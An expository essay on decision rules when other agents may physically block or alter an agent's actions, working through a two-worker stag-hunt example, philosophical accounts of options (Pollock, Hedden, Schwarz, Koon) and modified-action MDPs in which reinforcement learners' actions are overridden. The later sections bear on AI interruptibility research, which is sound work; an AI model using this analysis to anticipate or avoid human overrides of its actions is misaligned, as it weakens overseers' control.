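# Decision rules for agents whose actions may be physically interfered with by others

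## The problem, a worked case and the terms needed

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be certain what its actions will bring about. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. Game theory studies the same question when the result also depends on what other agents choose. Most work in both fields assumes that an agent always carries out the action it chooses, and that only the consequences are uncertain.

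Agents that share a physical space with others often have no guarantee that their actions will happen as chosen. Somebody can block a doorway, take a tool out of a worker's hand, push a robot off its course, or hit back while an action is still under way. *Interference* is another agent's physical effect on whether or how a chosen action happens. It can make the *executed action* (what in fact happens) differ from the *chosen action* (what the agent decides to do). An agent subject to interference needs to know what it can choose, which of those choices deserve consideration, and how to pick among them.

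### Two workers and a crate

Two workers are clearing a yard. Each must choose between Lift (take one end of a heavy crate that needs two people) and Carry (take a light load alone) without seeing what the other chooses. The table shows what one worker gets; the other worker's table is the same.

| | The other lifts | The other carries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lift** | 9 | 0 |
| **Carry** | 8 | 7 |

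Charness (2000) credits the numbers in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* to the economist Robert Aumann, who used them in 1990 in a variant of the stag hunt. In the original stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch something smaller alone.

Let r be the probability that the other worker in fact lifts. Averaging each row of the table with r and 1 − r as weights gives:

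- Lift: 9r + 0(1 − r) = 9r
- Carry: 8r + 7(1 − r) = 7 + r

Lift is at least as good as Carry when 9r ≥ 7 + r, which simplifies to r ≥ 7/8. This threshold is high, even though both workers would like to do the job together, because choosing Lift over Carry gains only 1 if the other lifts (9 instead of 8) but loses 7 if the other doesn't (0 instead of 7). The odds on the other lifting therefore have to be at least seven to one.

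The definition of r includes the words "in fact" because the partner may decide to lift and then be stopped. Suppose she decides to lift with probability 0.95, but one in ten of those times something stops her on the way to the crate and she takes a light load instead. Then r is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. This is below 7/8, so Carry is better by 7.855 to 7.695, although lifting would be better if she always carried out her decision.

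Real people playing this game have faced values of r on both sides of the threshold. Charness had students in Barcelona play it for money, with all payoffs multiplied by ten. Without communication, only 29% of choices were the equivalent of Lift, and at r = 0.29 lifting averages far less than carrying (2.6 against 7.3). In other sessions, one player in each pair first sent a written, non-binding note about what they intended to play. In 89 of 90 pairings the sender announced the equivalent of Lift, and in 79 of those 89 the sender then did it, a rate of 88.8%, just over the threshold. A receiver who trusted these notes and lifted would have averaged about 7.99 (in crate units), barely more than the 7.89 from carrying.

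Announcements had much less effect in Manchester. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, used payoffs of 1000, 900, 700 and 0, which give the same 7/8 threshold (1000r against 700 + 200r), and let both players announce their intentions by computer. After both had announced the risky choice, they made it slightly less than half the time. Aumann had predicted this kind of trouble. Each worker wants the other to lift whether or not she plans to lift herself, since 9 beats 0 and 8 beats 7, so she would say "I'm going to lift" in either case. The two experiments differ in too many ways (one announcement or two, paper or screen, different students) to show which difference mattered, but they make it hard to believe that anyone could work out r from the payoff table alone.

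### Three ways for the lift to fail

Suppose a worker chose Lift and the crate is still on the ground. One explanation is bad luck, such as a handle snapping while both workers had hold of the crate. *One-Off Decisions*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a delivery robot that can take a short route, with a 20% chance of falling down the stairs, or a long one, with a 1% chance. It can also wear pads, which slow it down and make a fall less damaging but no less likely. On the short route with pads, the textbook values a fall at 35 and a safe arrival at 95, so the average is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83. This is the best option, since the short route without pads averages 80.6 and the long route averages less than 80 with or without pads. The robot still falls on one trip in five, although it made the best choice each time.

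Another explanation is that the partner decided to carry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* distinguishes a decision problem, where the agent's beliefs concern a passive state of nature, from a game, where the consequences depend on other agents' choices. Unlike a handle, a partner has beliefs about what the other worker will do, and the workers' doubts about each other can be self-confirming. If each worker puts the other's chance of lifting below 7/8, both carry, and each then finds that the other did not lift.

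Another possibility is that the partner chose Lift and walked over to the crate, but a foreman pulled her away. This is interference. She made the right choice and no equipment failed, but her executed action differed from her chosen action. The foreman could equally have pulled away the first worker, and the payoff table has no cell for a worker who chose Lift but was prevented from lifting.

These similar-looking cases call for different responses, so combining them into one number, as someone who cares only about the next average payoff might, loses information about what to do next. Stronger handles protect against bad luck but don't make a reluctant partner more willing. Talking to the partner might help with that, but it won't stop the foreman from interfering. And a worker who blames her partner for what the foreman did will set r too low the next day, when the foreman is away.

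Interferers also differ in whether their actions depend on what the workers do. *Multiagent Framework*, from the same textbook, mentions treating nature as a special agent that has no preferences and just acts, perhaps at random. That description works well enough for a passer-by who sometimes blunders into the workers, but not for a rival who waits until the crate is off the ground.

### The vocabulary, applied to the yard

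A *state* describes whatever matters about the world at one moment, such as that the crate is on the ground, the partner is beside it and the foreman is off site. An *option* is something the agent can decide on, here Lift or Carry. An *outcome* is what results, such as "the crate is on the truck and nobody is hurt".

*Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and *One-Off Decisions* describes how to find it. After assigning numbers to the best and worst outcomes, we ask which gamble between those two the agent would find exactly as good as the outcome in question. In the yard, the best outcome has utility 9 and the worst 0. Giving "both carry" a utility of 7 therefore means the worker is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 7/9 chance of the joint lift and a 2/9 chance of standing alone at the crate. The 7 already reflects how the worker feels about gambling,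 so any further caution must have a basis other than the utilities.

The *expected value* of an action is the average of its utilities, each weighted by its probability given that action:

EV(A) = Σ U(O) · P(O | A), summed over the possible outcomes O.

The sums 9r and 7 + r are both instances. They use the same r for Lift and for Carry, which is reasonable as long as nobody can see the worker's choice and react to it. If somebody does, the chance that the partner lifts depends on her choice, say r₁ if she lifts and r₂ if she carries. She then has to compare 9r₁ with 7 + r₂, and no single threshold settles which is larger.

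An *equilibrium*, usually called a Nash equilibrium, is a combination of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) states the definition formally and applies it to a stag hunt. The yard has two equilibria in which neither worker chooses at random. If both lift, a worker who switches gets 8 instead of 9. If both carry, a worker who switches gets 0 instead of 7. In a third equilibrium, each worker lifts with probability 7/8, which leaves the other indifferent between lifting and carrying. The both-lift equilibrium has *payoff dominance* because it gives each worker at least as much as any other equilibrium. The both-carry equilibrium has *risk dominance* because it is the safer one to aim for when neither worker knows what the other will do.

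A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. For one crate on one morning, it is a single choice. When the yard is full of crates, today's work can also affect what a worker can do tomorrow, because if she strains her back she cannot lift for a week. The standard model for such repeated choices is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, in which the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. A policy for the yard might be "lift if the partner's hands are already on the crate and the foreman is away, otherwise carry".

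An *admissible action* is one that passes a stated test before the agent makes its final choice. Theories use quite different tests, so the term means little unless the test is specified.

### What the textbook model assumes

*One-Off Decisions* lists three premises: "Agents know what actions they can carry out"; the effect of each action is a probability distribution over outcomes; and utilities express the agent's preferences. Together they imply that an agent who acts only once should maximise expected utility.

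Interference undermines the first two premises but not the third. A worker may not know when she decides whether she will be able to lift, because that depends on the foreman. And if the foreman responds to her habits, she may have no stable probabilities to assign to Lift. *Multiagent Framework* calls the rules of the encounter a mechanism, which specifies the actions available to each agent and how those actions lead to outcomes. One can include the foreman in the mechanism, but the worker still has to know that he is there and what he tends to do.

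The list leaves a further premise unstated, that an agent who chooses an action thereby performs it. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, the philosopher John Pollock (2002) named this assumption action omnipotence and gave an everyday case against it. Someone is deciding between going to a movie and staying home with a book. He would enjoy the movie more, but he can only get there by bus, and he thinks there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The possible strike clearly matters to his decision, but it doesn't change the expected value of going to the movie, which averages only over what happens if he goes. The figure 9r has the same defect. It averages only over the cases in which the worker lifts, so it would still be 9r if the foreman stopped her half the time. In another of Pollock's cases, a war game, the opponent may destroy an airplane before its owner can even try to use it.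 That kind of failure needs separate treatment.

### Three routes to caution

Suppose a worker carries every day and never lifts. *Decisions under Uncertainty*, a set of teaching notes, says that what an agent should do depends on its ability (the options it has), its beliefs, and its preferences, including the tradeoffs it wants when there are risks. Any of these could make the worker cautious enough never to lift.

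A rule can affect a decision by removing options. If the site manager bans two-person lifts, an obedient worker carries even when she is certain that her partner would lift, and she gets 8 instead of 9. *stable social laws* (2022) studies rules of this kind. In its terms, a convention picks out one joint action, such as everyone keeping to the right of the road, while a social law prohibits some actions and leaves several others open.

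Guarded beliefs have the same effect. If her partner has lifted on 19 of the last 20 mornings, a worker might set r at 0.95, which gives Lift an expected value of 8.55 and Carry 7.95. If she distrusts so short a record, or suspects that the foreman is about, she might use 0.8 instead, which gives Lift 7.2 and Carry 7.8. She would then choose Carry while still maximising expected value. Risk dominance is similar, since in a symmetric game like this one it amounts to setting r at 1/2 and taking the better action, which is Carry by 7.5 to 4.5.

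The worker may instead use a different rule. The *worst-case rule* (maximin) ranks actions by the lowest payoff they can yield, which is 0 for Lift and 7 for Carry. This ranking does not depend on r, so she carries at both r = 0.5 and r = 0.99. Safety-first rules, which limit the chance of falling below a set floor before comparing average payoffs, also belong to this route.

We might learn which explanation is right by changing the worker's circumstances, but not by watching her carry. Each row of the table changes one thing in the original case. The worker under the ban believes r = 0.95 and would maximise expected value if there were no ban.

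| Change | Obeys a ban on lifting | Guarded belief, r = 0.8 | Worst-case rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Carry | Carry | Carry |
| Good evidence that r is 0.95 | Carry | Lift | Carry |
| A joint lift pays 100 instead of 9 | Carry | Lift | Carry |
| A lone lifter gets 7.5 instead of 0 | Carry | Lift | Lift |
| The manager drops the ban | Lift | Carry | Carry |

*Playing it Safe* (2023) gives a similar example of how attitude to risk can affect a choice independently of belief. In a two-player game with payoffs in money, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action expects 8 from one action and 7.5 from the alternative. The first action is therefore risk-dominant for players who care only about the average payoff. If the players are sufficiently averse to risk, the ranking can reverse, even though their beliefs about each other stay the same.

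Pessimism about other agents can also produce the same behavior as a different objective. In an experiment in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), agents played a stag hunt recast as a Markov decision process. Those trained with several standard methods learned to hunt the stag, while those trained with the paper's own risk-averse method learned to gather plants, the game's risk-dominant equilibrium. An observer who saw only the plant-gathering could attribute it just as easily to a different objective as to pessimism about the other player.

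The routes are sometimes combined. *stable social laws* mostly assumes agents who already use the worst-case rule, and it counts a law as stable when breaking it would be irrational for them. Whether a law is stable therefore depends on how the agents decide. In the yard, a worst-case worker has no reason to break a ban on lifting. A worker who maximises expected value and still puts r at 0.95, because she expects her partner to ignore the ban too, would gain 0.6 by breaking it, so the ban needs a penalty to deter her.

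## What an agent can choose when it may be prevented from acting

In the bus-strike case, the expected value of going to the movie was the same however likely the strike was. Analysts who apply decision theory usually reword the choice in such cases, so that the options become *trying* to go to the movie and staying home. Being stopped by a strike is then one possible outcome of trying. Pollock accepted part of this solution but argued that an agent may be unable even to try, and that a sound way of comparing actions must allow for that too.

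### The search for an action that cannot fail

Pollock calls an action infallibly performable if the agent is certain to be able to try it and certain to succeed if she tries. Decision theory works well for such actions, so one might hope to save it by applying it only to them. Simple bodily movements seem to be the best candidates.

To show that they don't qualify, he imagines an offer. You will get 10 dollars if you wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or 100 dollars if you wiggle your right one, and you have to choose now. Your right finger is paralysed now, and the paralysis may not have worn off by then. As with the movie, the expected value of wiggling the right finger ignores the risk of failure and stays at 100 dollars. Comparing attempts gives a more sensible answer. Trying to move the left finger is worth 10 dollars and trying to move the right one is worth 100p dollars,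 where p is the chance that it will move if you try, so the right finger is better only if p is above 0.1.

But an agent can also fail even to attempt something. Suppose someone shows you a wooden block, burns it up in an incinerator, and then asks you to paint it red. You can't paint it, and nothing you could do would even count as trying, because you believe the block is gone. If the burning was a trick and the block is safe, you still can't try to paint it while the trick fools you. If the block did burn but you believe it is sitting in front of some paint sprayers, you can try to paint it by throwing their switch. People can also be unable to try because they have no plan, have run out of paint, or don't know which block in a pile is the right one. Every decision comes before its action, if only by a few seconds, so any of these things can go wrong in between.

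Another person can therefore interfere with an attempt under way or prevent it from starting. If the foreman grabs the worker's arm as she heaves at the crate, she has tried to lift it and failed, but if he sends her to another yard before she reaches the crate, she hasn't had the chance to try.

### Pollock's measure

When an action may fail, it is better to use the expected value of trying it, which averages over successful and failed attempts, than to multiply the action's expected value by its chance of success. The multiplication leaves out the effort and harm involved in failed attempts. In Pollock's example, moving a boulder with a pry bar takes effort and may strain your back even if the boulder stays put. Suppose that moving it is worth 10, the effort is a loss of 2 and the chance of success is one in ten. Success then has a net value of 8, and multiplying that by 0.1 gives 0.8,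 which makes the attempt look worthwhile. But you lose the 2 whether or not the boulder moves, so the expected value of trying is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1.

That average still leaves out the cases in which no attempt takes place, such as when the opponent in the war game has already destroyed your airplane (which may be the opponent's whole strategy). The risk of losing the airplane should make a plan to attack with it less attractive. You might therefore multiply the expected value of trying by the probability of being able to try.

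Pollock shows with a small example why this discount is still not right. You get 10 dollars whatever you do. Action A would bring you another 10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it. If you can try it, you are sure to succeed. Action B would bring you 1 extra dollar for certain. The totals are 20 dollars for A and 11 for B. Halving A's total to reflect the 50% chance gives 10, which makes A look worse than B. But if you choose A and can't try it, you still have the first 10 dollars, so A averages 15. The discount should apply only to what an action adds. A then scores half of 10, which is 5, and B scores 1.

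To measure what an action adds, the fair comparison is with doing nothing in the cases where the agent could have tried the action. Otherwise, a useless action can appear valuable. Suppose you have no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a 20-dollar bill, and the action is to turn the bill around in your hand. You can try this only if you have won, so the expected value of trying is 20 dollars, while the expected value of doing nothing across all cases is almost zero. Turning the bill around therefore seems to add 20 dollars. But in the cases where you could have tried, you have the 20 dollars even if you do nothing, so the action adds nothing.

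Putting these steps together gives

V(A) = P(can try A) × [EV(try A, given can try) − EV(do nothing, given can try)].

Pollock calls V(A) the action's "expected utility," as distinct from its expected value, and sets V(A) to zero if the agent has no chance of being able to try the action.

He admitted that the formula looks ad hoc, since he had built it to fit examples. But it ranks actions exactly as a simpler idea does. Someone who chooses an action that she may be unable to try is in effect adopting a policy, "try A if you can", and doing nothing otherwise. The expected value of that policy is

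P(can) × EV(try A, given can) + P(cannot) × EV(do nothing, given cannot).

The expected value of doing nothing in either case is

P(can) × EV(do nothing, given can) + P(cannot) × EV(do nothing, given cannot).

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one cancels the "cannot" terms and leaves V(A). The value of doing nothing is the same for every action, so subtracting it never changes how the actions rank. In the dollar example, the two policies average 15 and 11, and subtracting the 10 you get anyway leaves 5 and 1.

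Suppose the worker in the yard puts r at 0.95, so lifting averages 8.55 and carrying averages 7.95. The foreman calls her away before she can touch the crate one morning in ten, but he never interferes with carrying. If doing nothing scores 0, lifting scores 0.9 × 8.55 = 7.695 and carrying scores 7.95, so she should carry. Lifting would be better only if her chance of reaching the crate were above about 93%.

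This result depends heavily on the assumption that she does nothing when she can't lift. If she can go back for a light load, the policy "lift if you can, otherwise carry" averages 0.9 × 8.55 + 0.1 × 7.95 = 8.49, which beats carrying every time. Pollock mentions such two-part policies only in passing, but they matter a lot to an agent whom others may block. As long as the light loads are still there and she loses nothing when the foreman calls her away, she should head for the crate however often he calls.

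### Decisions as options

Pollock changed how actions are scored. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, instead keeps ordinary expected value and changes the list of options to which it applies. He starts from the example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek that is mid-thigh deep. She is able to ford it, and getting across would be the best result for her, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden denies that she ought to ford the creek, since she is in no position to know that she can, and it would be bizarre to call her irrational for holding back.

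He sets three requirements for a theory of options. An agent must be able to take each of her options, she must believe that she can, and any two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. If options were whatever an agent can in fact do, Jane would have to ford the creek even if she doubted she could. If they were whatever she believes she can do, an overconfident Jane might have to do the impossible. And if they were whatever she knows she can do, a confident Jane at a shallow creek would have an option that a double with the same beliefs and desires would lack at a deeper one.

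Hedden treats an agent's options as the decisions she can make at that moment. Jane can decide to ford the creek even if the current then sweeps her away, so being swept away is one possible outcome of her decision, with its own probability. The foreman's possible interference is treated the same way. If deciding to lift has a one-in-ten chance of leading to nothing, it is worth 0.9 × 8.55 = 7.695, the same as on Pollock's measure.

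The two approaches differ when a decision has effects of its own. Pollock considered treating decisions as options but rejected the idea. Deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife and make him feel guilty, while running might do neither, and he thought these effects had no bearing on whether to run. Hedden describes someone who would rather stay home than go to church, but believes that God punishes people who decide to stay away and spares those who oversleep. Staying home might look attractive because it could happen through oversleeping, but the person can't decide to oversleep by accident, so the punishment should count in full.

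Interference gives some support to Hedden here. If the foreman reacts when the worker walks toward the crate, both approaches can include the harm from his reaction, since the walk is already part of trying to lift. If he can read her intention in her face and sends her home before she takes a step, the harm results from her decision alone, and she should take it into account.

### Whether an agent must be certain of its options

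A worker who merely believes that she can lift may still give some probability to being stopped. Even a small doubt causes trouble, as Schwarz explains in *Objects of Choice* (2020). He is nearly sure that he can raise his arms, but there is a tiny chance that his muscles have just stopped working. If raising his arms were an option, its expected value would cover only cases in which he isn't paralysed. Someone who dreads paralysis would then seem to have a reason to raise his arms, which is absurd. Similarly, a worker who dreads the foreman would have a reason to choose Lift simply because a completed lift would mean that the foreman had stayed away.

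The usual remedy is to count something as an option only if the agent is certain she can do it. *Options for Decision Theory* (Mullen 2018) holds that in a typical case an agent's options are the decisions she is certain she can make. Lifting is then not an option for a worker who thinks the foreman might stop her, but deciding to lift may be. Hedden at first required only belief, but *Options Must Be External* (Koon 2020) reports that he dropped this weaker requirement because he could not answer an objection about uncertain abilities. Under the belief requirement, someone who believes, without being certain, that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon might deserve blame for sensibly refusing to try.

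It is hard to be certain, though, even about one's own mind. Schwarz asks what evidence could make a person absolutely sure that he has the willpower to decide something, or that he has decided it. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which an experienced marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and controls his rifle so finely that he is choosing among thousands of slightly different postures. "Deciding to hit the target" describes all of them equally well, and the marksman doesn't know the exact angles of his joints. No description seems both precise enough to single out what he chooses and familiar enough for him to be certain that it applies.

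Schwarz's own proposal starts from a robot. When the robot works out that moving left would be useful, it sends its motors a command that normally moves it left. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to being stopped by an obstacle such as a slippery floor or a glass wall. Jeffrey would describe the robot's option as a gamble, moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. But these probabilities have to change whenever the robot learns something about the floor, and Jeffrey's description doesn't include a way for the robot to work them out.

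Schwarz therefore extends the robot's probabilities to include a label for each command. When the robot chooses a label, it sends the command and becomes certain only of the label, which implies nothing about the outside world. It learns from experience how likely it is to move left given that label, and under what conditions the command fails. Programmers commonly represent a robot's options in roughly this way, and planning models with separate chosen and executed actions use the same idea. Schwarz thinks human choice works similarly, with a label for whatever inner state controls the muscles.

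Of the proposals that keep ordinary expected value, this one best handles interference by another person. The worker has to learn what tends to follow when she tries to lift, including how often the foreman steps in and on what kind of day. She doesn't have to be certain that she can lift, or know exactly what she does with her muscles when she tries. Everyday descriptions usually work just as well as labels for her options, but Schwarz suggests switching to "deciding to lift" when the chance of failure is too large to ignore.

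### Blocking an action before the decision

A blocker could in principle act before the agent has decided anything. Philosophers have discussed such cases since 1969, when Harry Frankfurt imagined a demon who watches a person's brain and steps in if she is about to make the wrong choice. Mullen points out that merely suspecting there is such a demon creates a problem for an agent, even if no demon exists. A phobia can also stop someone from making a decision.

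His example is Brenda, another hiker at a creek. She thinks there is a 50% chance that a being called Black will strike her down just before she can decide to ford it. Continuing the hike has a utility of 10 for her, going home 0, and being struck down −50. If Brenda decides to ford the creek, Black has left her alone, so that decision has an expected value of 10 and, according to the theory, she should make it. But if she sets out to make it, she has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 50, which averages −20, so she should go home.

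Black might also strike before any earlier mental act, such as willing to decide, so looking for one doesn't help. Treating Brenda as unsure whether she faces a problem with Black or one without him doesn't help either. Fording is an option only in the problem without Black, so it scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 against 0 for going home, and the calculation omits the −50. Schwarz acknowledges that a merely suspected demon is a difficulty for his account too, and is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions.

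The result of Pollock's measure depends on what counts as doing nothing for Brenda. Mullen counts being struck down as doing nothing, so the policy "try to ford if you can" averages −20, which gives the right answer. But if doing nothing means standing safely on the bank, with a utility of 0, the measure gives 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5 and favours fording. Mullen also objects that, if Black might block the decision to go home too, the "do nothing" part of each policy includes cases in which Black strikes because of the other option. If he punished fording more harshly than going home, the harsher punishment would count against going home as well.

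The trouble arises because Black strikes only if Brenda is heading for the creek, which makes the strike a consequence of what she does. The opponent in the war game, by contrast, destroys the airplane whether or not its owner was about to use it, so the loss is a fact about her circumstances, and Pollock's measure suits it well. Physical interference by other people is usually easier to deal with than Black's. A foreman who can't tell what a worker is thinking has to wait for a visible sign, such as a glance at the crate or a step toward it. By then she has already decided, so his reaction can count among the outcomes of her decision.

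### Options outside the mind

Hedden replied to the demon case that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone whom a demon is watching in this way. Koon objects with a story about a gambler who can invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will redirect his thoughts if he is about to choose the woodchipper, but otherwise leaves him alone. He buys the tickets, so the angel does nothing, and we can surely still criticise him for not investing. Hedden later narrowed his claim to demons who block the option that looks best to the agent. Koon answered by replacing the angel with an imp who blocks investing. Even then, it would be irrational to choose the woodchipper over the tickets.

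Koon also argues, more generally, that an agent's options depend partly on the world outside her mind. For any agent, we can imagine a double in exactly the same state of mind whom an unseen bus is about to kill. The double has no time to do anything, even make a decision, so if options require ability, she has none. If options also depended only on the agent's state of mind, the original agent would have none either, and neither would anyone else. Koon keeps the requirement of ability and rejects the idea that options depend only on state of mind. He proposes that an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements, including mental acts, that are under the agent's conscious control over a short interval.

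On this view, a worker whose arm the foreman is already holding does not have the option of raising it, whether she knows this or not. If he is waiting behind the truck, she can still bend down and grip the handle, but she cannot complete the lift. This seems right as an account of what she could have done, but it is less useful to her beforehand, because she can't tell which options she has without knowing whether someone is behind the truck. Koon accepts a related drawback. If the gambler buys tickets without knowing that the imp would have stopped him from investing, he has chosen the best option he had, and so he escapes criticism that he seems to deserve.

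Koon's argument shows that options can still be interfered with even if they are defined as mental acts. For an agent choosing in advance, the practical course is to evaluate something she can at least begin, such as a decision, a command or a small movement, and to include interference among its possible outcomes. If the interference comes after she has begun, her choice of which of these to evaluate makes little difference to the result of the calculation.

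### Uncertainty about one's own later choices

An agent can also be unsure what she will do later. This is *agentive uncertainty* if she hasn't yet decided and could end it by deciding. It is *epistemic uncertainty* if only information could end it, as with the bus strike. People often can't tell which kind they have, because they don't know how much control they will have when the time comes.

Hedden discusses a professor who is invited to write an article. The best course is to accept and write it, and the worst is to accept and never write it, which the professor expects to happen. Suppose these are worth 10 and 0, and declining is worth 4. If writing is simply up to the professor, the professor should accept and write the article. If the professor's later self is as unpredictable as a stranger, accepting has an expected value of 10q, where q is the chance of writing the article, so declining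 is better whenever q is below 0.4.

Hedden thinks the professor should decline, because the professor's only options are the decisions available now. He considers an account of deciding, from the philosopher Michael Bratman, on which nobody can decide to do something they believe they won't do. On that account, "accept and write" isn't an option. Hedden thinks the professor can still be criticized, because declining, even if right, may reveal a weak will or rest on a low opinion of oneself that the evidence doesn't support.

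Pollock's measure discounts an action for the chance that the agent will be unable to try it, but not for the chance that the agent will simply not get around to it. For example, Pollock might decide to go to the grocery store and then let the afternoon pass without going, but he thought this tendency had no bearing on whether he should go.

The difference can change what the worker should do. Suppose she has to sign up on Monday for Friday's work, either the crate or the light loads, and will get 0 if she signs up for the crate and doesn't try to lift it. There is a 5% chance the foreman will move her to another yard before Friday. If that is her only doubt, signing up for the crate is worth 0.95 × 8.55, or about 8.12, which beats the 7.95 from carrying the light loads. If she also thinks there is a 10% chance she would lose her nerve, the figure drops to 0.95 × 0.9 × 8.55, or about 7.31,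 and she should sign up for the light loads.

Whether to include that last 0.9 depends on whether she can do anything about her nerve. If promising her partner would make her keep to the plan, she can promise and leave the 0.9 out. If she has broken such promises before, she has reason to include it and treat her later self much as she treats the foreman, as someone whose behavior she can predict but not control. Her partner has no such choice. The partner doesn't know what the worker will decide, and that uncertainty lowers the partner's own r whether it comes from the foreman or from the worker's nerve.

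## Planning when the executed action can differ from the chosen one

Suppose the worker has the nerve to lift and the foreman lets her reach the crate. Someone may still jostle her during the lift. Let δ be the chance of this, and suppose that it leaves her with 0, because she drops her end and has no time to fetch a light load. Nobody jostles a worker who carries. Lift is then worth 9r(1 − δ) and Carry is still worth 7 + r, so Lift is at least as good when

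r ≥ 7 / (8 − 9δ).

With no jostling, the threshold for r is the familiar 7/8. It rises to about 0.93 when δ is 0.05 and about 0.99 when δ is 0.1. Above δ = 1/9 the threshold is more than 1, so Lift is never best, even with a partner who is certain to lift. With such a partner, Lift gains 1 over Carry when it succeeds and loses 8 when it fails, so it has to succeed at least eight times in nine.

The partner probably runs the same risk. If each worker has an independent chance δ of being jostled, a partner who always decides to lift will lift with probability 1 − δ. Replacing r with 1 − δ lowers the highest tolerable δ from 11% to about 6%.

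A fallback changes the result, as it did when the foreman called her away. If she can still pick up a light load after a failed lift and loses nothing by the delay, Lift is worth 9r(1 − δ) + (7 + r)δ. This exceeds the value of Carry by (1 − δ)(8r − 7), so the threshold for r stays at 7/8 for any δ below 1.

More generally, let c be her payoff from a failed lift. If her partner is certain to lift, Lift is best as long as δ is at most 1/(9 − c). This limit is one in four when c is 5, one in nine when c is 0, and one in 49 if a jostle means a torn muscle worth −40. She therefore needs to know how bad a jostle would be for her as well as how likely it is.

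### A model that separates choice from execution

A jostle that injures the worker also affects what she can do on later days. A Markov decision process can represent such lasting effects, but the standard version assumes that the agent always carries out the action it chooses.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped this assumption. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* has the usual parts of an MDP, including a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. It adds one function,

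P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent follows policy π. In an ordinary MDP, this is simply the probability with which π picks a. In the modified version it can be anything. The next state and the reward depend only on the executed action.

Suppose a worker's policy is to lift with probability 0.5, carry with probability 0.3 and sweep with probability 0.2, and a locked gate keeps her from the crate she would lift. One natural choice of P_A gives lifting a probability of 0 and scales up the other two, to 0.6 for carrying and 0.4 for sweeping. Langlois and Everitt call the worker's own rule her virtual policy and the resulting pattern of behavior her empirical policy.

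P_A can depend on the agent's whole policy, not just on what the agent would do in its present state. The model therefore covers a foreman who studies a worker's habits and sends her home on Monday because of what she would do on Friday. It also covers cases that involve no other agent, such as when a robot's worn motors alter its actions.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) redrew the model with separate variables for the agent's decision and the action executed after any override. The new version shows that the agent sees the state when it decides, but not whether anyone will override that particular decision. The agent can still know how overrides usually work and choose its policy accordingly.

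In one small example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the mouse instead slipped with probability 0.75, choosing right would succeed with probability 0.3 and choosing left with probability 0.7, so the mouse should choose left even though the cheese is probably on the right. Slipping on ice isn't interference, but the calculation would be the same if a person pushed the mouse the wrong way that often.

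### What agents learn when others alter their actions

The mouse can do this calculation only if it knows how often it slips. An agent often has to learn such things from experience. In reinforcement learning (the "RL" of Langlois and Everitt's title), an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy. Langlois and Everitt showed that several standard methods, which lead to the same best policy in an ordinary MDP, can lead to different policies when something alters the agent's actions.

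To see why, consider an agent that can reach its destination by a cliff path or an inland path. The inland path always pays 6. On the cliff path there is one dangerous step, where the agent can step forward, which pays 10, or step off the edge, which pays −100. The agent would never choose to step off, but with probability α somebody else takes over the step and sends it over the edge. The cliff path is therefore worth

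10(1 − α) − 100α = 10 − 110α,

which is at least 6 only if α is at most 4/110, or about 3.6%. Suppose α is in fact 10%. The cliff path then averages −1, and a well-informed agent would go inland.

One way to learn this is to try out whole policies and compare their total rewards. Evolution strategies do so by repeatedly making small random changes to a policy and keeping those that score well. They optimise what Langlois and Everitt call the *reward maximisation* objective. An agent that learns this way will find that going inland brings 6 and the cliff path −1. It doesn't need to know why, so any kind of alteration affects its choice. But such methods don't use the step-by-step structure of the problem, which usually makes learning much harder.

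Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, estimates a value Q(s, a) for executing each action a in each state s. In the long run, these values satisfy the *Bellman optimality* equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state, E is an average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. P_A does not appear in this equation. The agent records each result under the action that happened, so when somebody pushes it off the cliff, it learns about the action of stepping off. Its value for stepping forward stays at 10. Because it values a state by the best action available there, it also values reaching the dangerous step at 10, and it prefers the cliff path to the inland one. It will go on making this choice however often it falls.

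Sarsa, another common method, values the next state by the action the agent takes there, which may not be the best one. If somebody can alter that action, the method has two versions. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, so once the agent has settled on stepping forward, it values the dangerous step at 10, as Q-learning does. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that is actually executed next. One time in ten this is a fall, so the agent values the dangerous step at −1 and goes inland.

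Even Empirical Sarsa accounts for alterations only at later steps. When the agent compares its present actions, it uses the value of each action assuming that action occurs. Suppose the worker learns this way and records a jostled lift as a separate action, "drop the crate". If r is 0.95 and δ is 0.2, she will value Lift at 8.55 and Carry at 7.95, so she will keep choosing Lift, although choosing it yields only 6.84 on average. Pollock found the same omission in the expected value of going to the movie.

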